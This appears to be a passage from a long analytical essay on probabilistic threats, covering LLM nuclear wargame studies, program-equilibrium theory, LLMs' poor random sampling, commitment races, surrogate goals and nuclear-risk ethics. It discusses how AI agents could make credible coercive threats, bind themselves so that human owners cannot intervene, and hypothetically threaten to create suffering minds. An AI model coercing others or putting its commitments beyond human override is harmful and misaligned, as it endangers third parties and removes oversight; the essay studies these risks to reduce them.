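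The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a long game offers more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. But the last two rows both describe single decisions, and their results are almost as far apart as they could be. Payne warned that newer versions would soon replace the models he tested, as they now have. The percentages may be different for newer models, but their answers will probably still depend heavily on what they have to gain and whether anyone can retaliate.

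Neither of the August papers tested a threat that leaves something to chance. Touchent's opponent couldn't retaliate, so there was no shared disaster to risk. Jensen and colleagues offered a choice between threatening force and using it, with no option to create a danger that neither side fully controlled. When they let models reject the listed options and propose their own, the models mostly combined the listed ones or attached conditions to them.

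Jensen and colleagues did find randomness in the models' own answers. They put each question to each model five times, and on questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent. Some variation is normal, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and the researchers also shuffled the order of the options. Still, answers this unstable are a good reason to accept Matlin's (2026) argument in *Position* that no wargame using language models should guide policy without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now such games are best used to find the models' weaknesses.

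A government that asked one of these models once and followed its answer would in effect be drawing lots over whether to make a nuclear threat. A lottery threat gives its target a reason to give way, but this draw wouldn't, because the opponent wouldn't know the odds and couldn't avoid the draw by complying. The government could also keep asking until it got the answer it wanted, so it would still control the decision.

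## Would AI agents build randomness into their threats?

A government that asks a language model for advice can ignore the answer or ask again. A software agent, a program that acts on somebody's behalf, might not have that freedom. Its designers could publish its code, give it instructions that nobody could later change, and connect it to a source of random numbers. It could then make the kind of lottery threat that Schelling's arithmetic assumes, in which the threatener must hold the draw and accept the result. This would be engineered randomness, in which a designer deliberately builds a chance mechanism into a threat and sets its probability.

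Nearly all the research on agents with these abilities is mathematical. The experiments cover narrower questions, such as whether a language model can pick a number at random.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who each submit a computer program to act for them. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. The paper begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program. The threat to defect is credible because the other side can read it in the program's text, and nobody can change that text once the programs run.

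Tennenholtz also let a program give a probability for each action. He proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. If a program detects that the other program departs from the agreed text, it does whatever hurts the offender most. This may mean choosing among actions at random, because an offender who could predict the punishment might avoid it. Schelling set aside this use of randomness, which keeps an opponent from anticipating a move.

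*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) lets players base their choices on a shared random draw. In one game, two players want a prize worth 10. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets the prize. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both yield, neither gets anything. When the players randomise separately and yield with the same probability, the best they can do is yield three eighths of the time. Each then averages about 3.1, because both fight 39 per cent of the time and both yield 14 per cent of the time. If they use a single coin toss to decide who yields, each averages 5.

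They can toss this coin without trusting each other or anyone else. Each submits a number between 0 and 1 along with its proposed deal, and the draw is the sum of the two numbers with the whole part dropped, so 0.83 and 0.45 give 0.28. If either player picks its number evenly at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other picks. A player who proposes a different deal faces punishment. Kalai and colleagues proved that commitments of this kind can support every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, including a shared lottery. The players supply all the randomness when they choose what to submit, so their commitment devices don't need to randomise.

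*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended the theory to players with secrets. For example, a country might be able to prove its army is strong only by letting in inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. In the paper, agents reveal secrets only to agents committed to doing the same, and they coordinate through a random signal they all trust.

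Their programs also need chance because two programs that decide by simulating each other may never stop. One remedy, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) also analyses, is for each program to cooperate unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise copy what the opponent would do. If that probability is 1 per cent, two such programs stop after about 100 layers of simulation on average. An opponent can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but by DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula it can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

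Chance has several uses in these theorems, but making threats believable isn't one of them. The threats are believable because the theorems assume that the programs will run as written.

### What would chance add?

Suppose two companies' agents share a database that neither company could rebuild. One agent, the target, can copy records it has agreed to leave alone, which would earn its company $10,000 and cost the other company the same amount. The other agent, the threatener, can delete the database, which would cost each company $1 million. Suppose also that one target in 20 copies the records whatever the threat, perhaps because of a bug or a lost message.

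A threatener that can prove it is bound doesn't need chance to make its threat credible. The target can read a program that always deletes the database after copying as easily as one that does so 1 per cent of the time. But the 1 per cent threat is just large enough to cancel the target's expected gain, and the threatener loses far less on average when the threat fails to deter.

| Threat | Average cost to the threatener | Most it can lose if the target defies |
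|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Certain deletion of the whole database | $50,500 | $1,010,000 |
| 1% chance of deleting the whole database | $1,000 | $1,010,000 |
| Certain deletion of 1% of the database | $1,000 | $20,000 |

Here chance scales down a punishment that comes in only one size. It would also limit the damage if the program wrongly detected copying.

The last row assumes that the agent can delete records one at a time and that each is worth the same. Deleting 1 per cent of them is certain to wipe out the target's $10,000 gain. This deters as well as the lottery and costs the threatener the same on average, but never more than $20,000. A threatener that can divide the punishment therefore has little reason to gamble.

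There are exceptions. A target that dislikes risk may fear a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million more than a certain loss of $10,000. A company with only $200,000 may fear the lottery less, because it can lose no more than that, which makes its expected loss only about $2,000. The lottery is also slightly cheaper if every deletion, large or small, brings a $5,000 legal bill, because it rarely leads to a deletion.

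Software agents should usually be able to divide a punishment. They can slow a connection, withhold part of a payment or release a few stolen files, much as the Chevalier d'Eon published a few extracts from his letters. Money is the easiest punishment to divide, and it may also be the easiest for an agent to commit to. An agent could lock a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that pays out automatically when its conditions are met. The punishments that are hardest to divide, such as war, mostly happen in the physical world, where an agent would find it hardest to prove that it was bound by its threat. Building in randomness requires a punishment that can't be divided and a way for the agent to prove it is bound, and there may not be many punishments that meet both conditions.

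Randomizing the threat is useful only when the target can see how the threatener will act but the threatener can't see as much about the target. A threatener that can read the target's code will know whether a threat of certain deletion would work, and can either make that threat or make none.

If the threatener can't prove that it is bound to carry out its threat, the target will discount any risk it states, as it would with a human threatener. Suppose the target thinks there is a one in five chance that the threatener is bound. It will then treat a threat of certain deletion as a 20 per cent risk, which is easily enough to deter it, but the 1 per cent lottery as a 0.2 per cent risk, which is not.

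A target may find a lottery that only the threatening agent can observe even harder to believe than a threat of certain action, because a bluff is so hard to detect. If an agent threatens certain deletion and doesn't carry it out, the target knows it was bluffing. But an agent that threatens a 1 per cent chance of deletion and then does nothing has done what an honest agent would do 99 times out of 100.

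An agent that can't prove it is bound can still do what Schelling's climber does and start the danger at once. It could run a faulty maintenance program that has a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping the database each hour, and stop it only when the target destroys its copy of the records. The target can inspect this program. Each hour costs each company about $1,000 on average, so the target should give in at once if it expects the threatener to continue for more than about ten hours, and wait if it expects the threatener to stop after three. The threatener still has to choose to continue, but it only has to accept another $1,000 of risk at a time. This is again a contest in risk-taking, which software doesn't change much.

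### What does a believable draw need?

An agent can prove that it is bound to a lottery only if neither side can bias the draw, both sides can check the probability, and nobody can stop the result from taking effect.

Cryptographers have a good method for fair draws between rivals. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes its main ingredient, a commitment scheme. Like someone sealing a note in an envelope, a sender fixes a value without revealing it, and can later reveal it and prove that it hasn't changed. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which each side publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell which, but its maker can prove it by revealing the factors. For a 1 per cent draw, each company could seal a number from 0 to 99. They would then open the envelopes and add the numbers, and a sum of 0 or 100 would mean deletion.

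This works when the two sides want opposite results, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a custody dispute, because each can protect itself by choosing its own number at random. But after a target has defied a threat of shared disaster, both sides want a harmless draw. The threatener can privately tell the target that it has chosen 41, and the target can then submit any number except 59. A target that expects this help has no reason to fear the draw.

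The random number must therefore come from a source that the two sides couldn't rig even if they worked together. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents without a trusted supplier of random signals could all use the same natural source of randomness. The winning numbers of a national lottery would also work, if the threatener had specified in advance which week's numbers counted.

The target can't check the probability by watching the results, because even with an honest 1 per cent draw, 100 draws in a row come out harmless 37 per cent of the time. The target has to read the agent's code, and DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the agent must then show that the published code really governs its behaviour. Publishing the code may also give away its owner's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side put a copy of its agent in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each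 other but can report only what their owners' commitments allow. Checking a commitment is harder with neural networks, because it may be spread across a huge number of parameters that another developer's agent can't interpret. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

Agents are more likely to know a little about each other, for instance that they come from the same company. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, modelled this partial transparency by giving each program only a belief about which program it was facing. In their simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. The study used simple programs rather than commercial AI agents, and it didn't test threats. But a threat of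 this sort depends on the same knowledge as a promise, so it should also become less believable when agents know less about each other.

A credible threat also requires that nobody can interfere after the random draw. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives the example of two robots that act by pressing buttons. Each may be able to read the other's program and still not know whether the program's output controls the robot's finger. In the database example, an engineer could disconnect the server or restore a hidden backup after a bad draw, and both companies would want him to.

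DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency and commitment abilities their theory requires. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) similarly reported that mutual transparency between programs had no practical applications yet, and that agents that could bind themselves were not yet widespread.

### Language models make bad dice

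The language model behind an AI agent normally picks its words partly at random. But models have done poorly when researchers tested whether they could make a random choice with stated odds.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, mostly tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, already an old model, and repeated each request 200 times. When they asked for answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30, it gave A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. Asked to toss a coin, it answered heads 85 per cent of the time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 78 per cent of the time, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 about half the time.

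If a model treated a threat in the same way, it would never carry out a punishment it was instructed to carry out 1 per cent of the time, and would always carry out one it was instructed to carry out 70 per cent of the time. A target with access to the same model could discover this by running it a few hundred times.

Other tests covered more recent models. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions. When they requested each of 1,000 numbers separately, ten of the models failed on every distribution. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, set 448 problems and checked whether 100 answers to each could plausibly have come from the right distribution. No model passed more than 40 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed about 15 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5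 per cent, both less than a much smaller open model. Letting models reason first helped somewhat.

The training that makes models useful seems to be part of the reason they choose numbers unevenly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests, and found that number choices became less even in all 15 pairs. Jang and colleagues saw the same pattern in three families of models. In a fourth, the errors grew at each further stage of training.

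AI agents could still make lottery threats despite these failures. GPT-4o could describe the distributions accurately even though it couldn't draw from them, and Abaskohi and colleagues cite research in which leading models turned random numbers supplied from outside into draws with roughly the right odds. An agent that can run code can call a proper random number generator in one line. The failures matter more for an agent that is simply told to act at random, because its threat would not have the odds its designer intended, and nobody could work out the real odds from its instructions.

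Jensen and colleagues' models gave varying answers to the same question about nuclear escalation. Those answers don't necessarily conflict with these results, because the models were giving advice and nobody had asked them to hit a particular probability. A language model can give inconsistent advice when a designer wants consistency and still be too predictable to make a fair draw.

None of these tests involved a threat, and the models in Payne's simulated crises had accidents imposed on them but had no way to build randomness into their own threats. Whether an agent with suitable tools would choose to do so remains untested.

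### Targets can commit too

A target's designers can also use commitment, for example by building an agent that visibly never gives in. A threatener that reads the agent's code gains nothing by threatening it, whatever the odds that the threat would be carried out. Hammond and colleagues compare this to a government's refusal to negotiate with terrorists. They add that some threateners will act anyway, so such a policy may lead to deaths in the short run even if it saves more lives later.

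Two sides that each try to commit first are in what researchers call a commitment race. An agent wants to bind itself to carry out a threat before its target binds itself to ignore threats, and the target wants to bind itself first. If each acts without checking what the other has done, the agent may be unable to withdraw its threat and the target unable to yield, like two drivers in a game of Chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels. The danger is theoretical so far, but fast software would leave people very little time to notice it.

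Lotteries would make a collision in such a race less damaging. If both companies in the database example had committed to certain deletion, they would lose the database, whereas if each had committed to a 1 per cent chance of deletion, they would lose it about 2 per cent of the time. A designer who worries about commitment races therefore has a reason to use chance even if the agent's threats would be fully believed without it. But less damaging collisions would also give agents less reason to stay out of the race, so collisions might become more frequent.

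Clifton suggests that agents could avoid the collision by committing to carry out a threat only if the other side refuses a particular compromise, chosen so that both expect to do better than they would in a game of Chicken. In Slantchev's version of the game, each side can expect −0.2, so both should prefer any deal that gives each of them zero. But the two agents may have different compromises in mind. *Boomerang*, an online proposal, would add a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. After the delay, each agent could confirm or withdraw its commitment based on what the others had decided. Both ideas require agents to hold back when binding themselves first looks most profitable.

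The owner of a threatened AI agent can also make failed threats harmless without using chance, by giving the agent a surrogate goal. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his agent gives her what she wants. Bob can tell his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. A threat to burn the money is then as likely to work, and if it fails and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing. Alice loses no leverage, so she has less reason to object to this than to an agent that ignores all threats.

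Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested ways to make language models behave like this in 101 scenarios. Explaining the idea to a model in its instructions worked badly. Extra training worked much better, as did a chain of separate requests in which the model first detected a threat against the surrogate goal, then translated it into an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation without seeing the original. The chain had the fewest side effects. The experiments measured only how the threatened agent responded, so they don't show that a real threatener would choose the harmless threat. For that, Alice would still have to believe that Bob's agent cared about the burnt money.

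### People who can pull the plug

Most AI agents have owners who can shut them down, and a company that sees its agent about to destroy $1 million of the company's property will probably shut it down. If the target thinks the owner would step in nine times out of ten after a bad draw, it will treat a stated risk of 1 per cent as 0.1 per cent. The designer could compensate by raising the stated risk to 10 per cent, but if the owner was not watching, the real risk would be ten times what deterrence required.

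Hammond and colleagues note that a machine's commitment may be believable only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives owners a reason to hand over more control. They want to limit the kinds of commitments agents may make and keep humans in the loop wherever the stakes are high. They also propose agents that can renegotiate commitments when circumstances change. An agent that can renegotiate after a bad draw can't make a convincing lottery threat, so these safeguards would also remove most ways of building randomness into threats.

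But a human with an off switch may not use it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A target can't safely assume that a supervisor will stop the punishment, especially if it takes effect faster than a person can react.

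Developers can also train models not to coerce anyone. Hammond and colleagues call for design strategies that stop AI systems from using coercive tactics or giving in to them, and suggest changing training data to reduce traits such as vengefulness. A target that knew about such training would have good reason to doubt the model's threats. But a short piece of ordinary code can make the random draw and delete the database in the model's place, and training the model doesn't change code that a person has already written.

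## What does the randomness cost when deterrence fails?

Suppose the target in the database example has copied the records, and the threatener's program is about to hold its draw, with a 1 per cent chance of deleting a database worth $1 million to each company. The draw can't undo the copying. It adds an expected loss of $10,000 to the $10,000 the threatener has already lost, and both companies would now be better off without it. Schelling wrote that the purpose of such threats is "deterrence ex ante, not revenge ex post".

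If the threatener can still cancel the draw, it will want to, and its threat was a bluff. If it can't, its expected loss is *p* times *D*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster and *D* is the harm the disaster would do to it, and it gains nothing from this target in return. Later targets may take its threats more seriously if they learn that it went through with the draw, but after a general nuclear war there might not be any later targets.

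When two sides share a risk, as the two climbers do, deterrence doesn't fail at a single moment. The threatener can end the risk at any time by giving way, but it then loses what it was protecting, and it has already run the risk up to that point. If the danger was 0.1 per cent an hour and the threatener held out for ten hours before giving way, it ran a risk of about 1 per cent and gained nothing.

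### When a lottery does less harm than a certain threat

A threat of certain disaster that fails 1 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 0.01*D*. A lottery with a 5 per cent chance of disaster has half that expected loss if it fails 10 per cent of the time. If it fails 30 per cent of the time, its expected loss is 0.015*D*, and the certain threat is safer. The expected losses are equal when the lottery fails 20 per cent of the time. In general, a lottery with probability *p* of disaster loses its advantage once it fails 1/*p* times as often as the certain threat.

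| Threat | How often it fails | Chance of disaster overall | Expected loss from the disaster | Full expected loss if *v* = 1 and *D* = 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain disaster | 1% | 1% | 0.01*D* | 2.01 |
| 5% lottery | 10% | 0.5% | 0.005*D* | 1.1 |
| 5% lottery | 20% | 1% | 0.01*D* | 2.2 |
| 5% lottery | 30% | 1.5% | 0.015*D* | 3.3 |

The last column also includes *v*, the stake the threatener loses when a target defies it and no disaster follows. With a lottery that fails more often, the threatener loses the stake more often, so its own break-even point is slightly lower, at about 18 per cent. For people who would suffer in the disaster but don't care about the stake, the break-even point is still 20 per cent.

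The same rule explains why, in an earlier example, a 0.5 per cent threat led to more disasters than a 2 per cent threat. The smaller threat was a quarter of the size but failed five times as often.

A lottery may fail more often than a threat of certain disaster. Schelling warned that "it may degrade the threat to put too much safety in it", and nobody has measured how failure rates change with the stated risk. But if the certain threat would fail more than 5 per cent of the time, a single 5 per cent draw brings fewer disasters even if every target defies it. Compellent threats by nuclear states failed about four times in five in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. Few of those were threats of nuclear war, but a government that expected to fail anywhere near that often would be very unwise to commit itself to certain disaster if defied.

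Each of these figures covers a single challenge. A target that defies a risky threat and escapes disaster can defy it again, which it could not do if the threat were certain to be carried out. If the target defies the threat up to ten times, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster each time, the overall chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

### Danger when the target complies

Schelling also considered threats that go off by accident. A gun may fire before the victim can hand over his wallet, and a dog that bites trespassers may bite other people too. If the 5 per cent lottery that fails to deter 10 per cent of the time also has a 0.5 per cent chance of going off when the target complies, the overall chance of disaster rises from 0.5 to 0.95 per cent, and nearly half of that risk comes from cases in which the target complied.

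Schelling's calculation assumes that the risk of an accident is proportional to the size of the threat, so scaling a threat down also makes accidents rarer. A dog twice as likely to bite burglars, for example, would also be twice as likely to bite the postman. This assumption suits watchdogs and speeding cars better than warning systems. A satellite that can mistake sunlight for a missile will do so just as often, whatever probability of carrying out the threat its owner has announced.

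Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false, reasoning that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds over a missile base in Montana were reflecting sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out stray sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up to produce such a reflection.

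How close this came to war is less clear than the popular story suggests. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov told his superiors that this one was false. Schwartz and Horowitz write instead that he decided not to report the warning, and that a report could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. Three more levels of command stood above his, and any of them could have caught the error. Soviet forces were also organised to absorb a first strike before retaliating. A warning could at most have led to a preliminary order to ready the missiles, and the launch would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Weiner's view that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war is therefore hard to accept. Petrov still deserves credit for a difficult judgement, because he didn't know what his superiors would do with a confirmed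 alarm.

The Soviet Union gained nothing from whatever risk there was that night. The United States had not defied a demand, and since the alarm stayed secret for years, it couldn't have frightened anyone in Washington into being more careful. The designers did learn from it. According to Forden and colleagues, the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight couldn't cause a false alarm in both at once.

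### Small risks add up

A threatener who survives one risk will probably take others. If each occasion carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The opponent's forces also create risks, and a disaster that starts on either side ruins both. If each side creates an independent 1 per cent risk, the combined risk on each occasion is 1.99 per cent.

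| Risk on each occasion | After 20 occasions | After 100 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% from each of two sides | 33% | 87% |

A government that looks at one crisis at a time won't notice how the risk adds up. A 1 per cent risk of disaster may be worth running for a big enough stake, and it may look just as worthwhile the next time, but a government that runs it every time will more likely than not suffer one within 70 crises.

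Estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts it at about 1 per cent a year, meaning anywhere from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. Over the 85 years that a child born today might live, that range implies a 25 to 92 per cent chance of nuclear war. Looking back over 66 years, Lundgren put the expected probability of a nuclear war in that period above 50 per cent, or a little over 1 per cent a year.

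Specialists asked for a forecast give lower figures than Hellman's 1 per cent a year. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over about 20 years, these come to roughly 0.26 and 0.05 per cent a year.

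Hellman reaches his figure by ruling out higher and lower ones. A yearly risk of 10 per cent is too high, because the world would then have had only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving the 66 years since 1955. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low, because the world could then carry on for about a thousand years before the danger became serious. At one crisis like Cuba every 66 years, it would face 15 in that time, and he doubts it would survive them all. His case against 0.1 per cent depends on how dangerous Cuba was. If such a crisis carries a one-in-three risk of war, as Kennedy thought possible, 15 would almost certainly lead to war. But Hellman also quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who put the risk at one in 100. Fifteen crises would then have only a 14 per cent chance of leading to war, and 0.1 per cent a year would no longer look too low.

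He has a good reason for counting near misses as well as wars. Before the first fatal crash of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in July 2000, its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. By the usual statistics it was still perfectly safe, because nobody had died in a crash. The fatal crash began with a burst tyre. An engineer could have seen the danger from the tyre failures and punctures, because data from other aircraft gave some idea of how often a fuel leak causes a fire, but nobody has comparable data on how often a nuclear near miss turns into a war.

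### What the quiet years are worth

A long peace, like the safe record of Kroenig's 20 crises, is only weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war is still 45 per cent.

The record is still informative because nobody knows the true rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent a year, which averages 1 per cent. After 80 years without nuclear war, the lower rate is about four times as likely as the higher, and the average falls to 0.44 per cent. The same uncertainty lowers long-term forecasts. With a fixed risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of war within a century is 63 per cent, but with an even chance of the two rates it is 47 per cent. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes this point against people who compound a one-year estimate over many years. In its more realistic example,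 the usual method gives a 76 per cent chance of nuclear war over 100 years, and a method that allows for learning gives 57 per cent.

Dynomight's *Datasets that change the odds you exist* argues for modestly lowering the estimated yearly risk of nuclear war after 62 uneventful years. It imagines someone who juggles chainsaws while free climbing and says after a few months that it must be safe. His survival is evidence, but not enough to outweigh the strong reasons for thinking the hobby dangerous. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that survival is no evidence at all about the risk of events that would destroy the Earth, because nobody would be left to observe the alternative. That argument has less force for nuclear war, which would probably leave many people alive.

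Even the lowest of these estimates is well above what engineers have accepted for nuclear accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* applies the criterion from a 1957 American report on accidental detonations to full-scale nuclear war, which gives an acceptable risk of about 0.0005 per cent a year, or once in 200,000 years. The superforecasters' figure is about 100 times higher.

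### People who never agreed to the gamble

Many of the people a nuclear war would kill have no part in the dispute that starts it, and the threatener leaves them out of the calculation. In the earlier worked example, with one target in ten beyond deterring, any risk between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent was worth threatening. If other people's losses count equally and come to ten times the threatener's own, the upper limit falls to about 0.4 per cent. That is below the 0.5 per cent needed to deter, so no threat is worth making. The same is true whenever other people's losses are more than about eight times the threatener's.

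The usual defence is that every alternative is dangerous too. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) holds that some risk is unavoidable, that nuclear use is a greater evil than the threat of it, and that the moral task is to lower the risk. If a small shared risk prevents a conventional war that would have killed millions, refusing to run it may lead to more deaths on average. A threat that leaves the outcome to chance can be defended in the same way if it does less expected harm than a certain threat. The risk can also be reduced without giving up deterrence. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six measures, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk, though the same experts gave that network only a 15 per cent chance of being built.

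In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka (1987) suggests that even if it would be wrong to retaliate, intending to do so may prevent serious offences "without actually harming anyone". This defence suits a threat that nobody ever has to carry out, but it is a poor defence of brinkmanship, where making the threat itself puts people in danger.

*Immoral Risks* (Lackey, 1985) first attacks deterrence on its defenders' own terms. Lackey had argued earlier that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least 15 times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Judged by lives lost, deterrence is then better only if it makes war more than 15 times less likely, and he didn't believe that it did. This is the break-even rule for lotteries applied to a different pair of policies, and it has the same weakness, because nobody knows either probability.

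Expected deaths may not be the right measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do. The second has half the expected deaths, but it seems reasonable to prefer the first because of a special desire to avoid large disasters. Someone who thinks that way will want a bigger benefit from a nuclear threat than they would if they considered only expected deaths.

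Others start from rights, and ask whether a right not to be killed includes a right not to be exposed to a small chance of being killed. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance must be for imposing it not to violate the right, and no one has found a convincing threshold. A complete ban on imposing risk would rule out driving through a town where anyone else lives. Requiring everyone's actual consent would do the same, because any resident could refuse.

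The encyclopedia describes one way out, which is to allow risks that people impose on one another as part of a fair system that benefits them all. You may drive near me because I may drive near you, and we both gain from having roads. Lackey applies a similar test to deterrence and finds that deterrence fails it. By his count, two thirds of the world's people in 1985 lived in countries that practised no nuclear deterrence. They bore some of the danger but could impose none in return, and the nuclear powers were working to keep them unable to do so. The possible harm is also much greater than that from driving. Lackey calculates that if a nuclear winter killed 200 million people outside the United States, American drivers would need 10,000 years to kill as many.

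Rendall (2021) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* that third parties would suffer most of the damage from a major nuclear war, and that future generations would be the largest group among them. Defenders of deterrence can reply that neutral countries benefit if it prevents another world war, and some surely do. But future generations can't impose a risk on anyone now alive, and much of the security that deterrence provides goes to people who will die before those generations are born.

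In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) weighs two evils, nuclear war and Soviet domination. He argues that a policy that makes the worse evil less likely is better unless it makes the lesser one more likely by a significantly larger amount. On those grounds he preferred giving up American nuclear weapons to keeping deterrence as it was. He admits that the argument depends on nuclear war being fairly likely. Suppose war is ten times as bad as domination. Cutting the risk of war from 5 per cent to 1 would then justify up to 40 extra percentage points of risk of domination, whereas cutting it from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 would justify only 4. People who agree about values can therefore disagree about policy because one accepts Hellman's estimate of the risk of war and another accepts the superforecasters'.

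Weiner is concerned more with who accepts the risk than with how large it is. She argues that if avoiding nuclear war depends partly on luck, the public in a democracy should give informed consent to the gamble. In practice it can't, because secrecy keeps even members of Congress from seeing the targeting plans, and officials refine deterrence instead of comparing it with alternatives. More openness would help, but it wouldn't fully answer her objection. In American polls, majorities favour both eliminating nuclear weapons and keeping a strong deterrent, so it isn't obvious what the public would consent to. American voters also can't consent on behalf of people in Brazil or Indonesia.

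### Threats of suffering

Some researchers worry about threats whose outcome would be worse than mass death. Clifton's 2020 research agenda on conflict between AI systems came from a group that aims to prevent suffering on a vast scale. A powerful AI system might learn that its target cares about the welfare of others, and threaten to create or mistreat huge numbers of minds, perhaps in software, that can suffer. If the threat failed and the system had bound itself to carry it out, only the system's resources would limit the harm.

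A lottery can limit the expected harm from a well-judged draw, but not from malfunctions. A worse outcome deters at a smaller probability, so the expected harm from the draw stays close to what the target would gain by defiance. The usual target, which gains 1 by defiance, must face a risk of 1 in 200 if it would lose 199, but only 1 in 200,000 if it would lose 199,999. Malfunctions don't become rarer as the outcome gets worse. If the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting by mistake, the expected loss from mistakes alone is about 0.02 in the first case. In the second it is 20, far more than anything the two sides were disputing.

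All of this is speculative, since no one has shown that software can suffer and no AI system is known to have made such a threat. Sceptics can also object that a harm with no upper limit can be made to outweigh every other concern as long as its estimated probability is above zero.

Even a small probability of enormous harm deserves some weight. Physicists assessing a particle collider once described a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth as "a comfortable margin of error". *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* rightly objects to this description, because at today's population such a risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The physicists did have evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of similar natural collisions. Threats between AI systems have no such record. Designers can more easily reduce the harm than estimate its probability, for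 example by using surrogate goals, which would direct a threat at something harmless before anyone learns whether it was a bluff.
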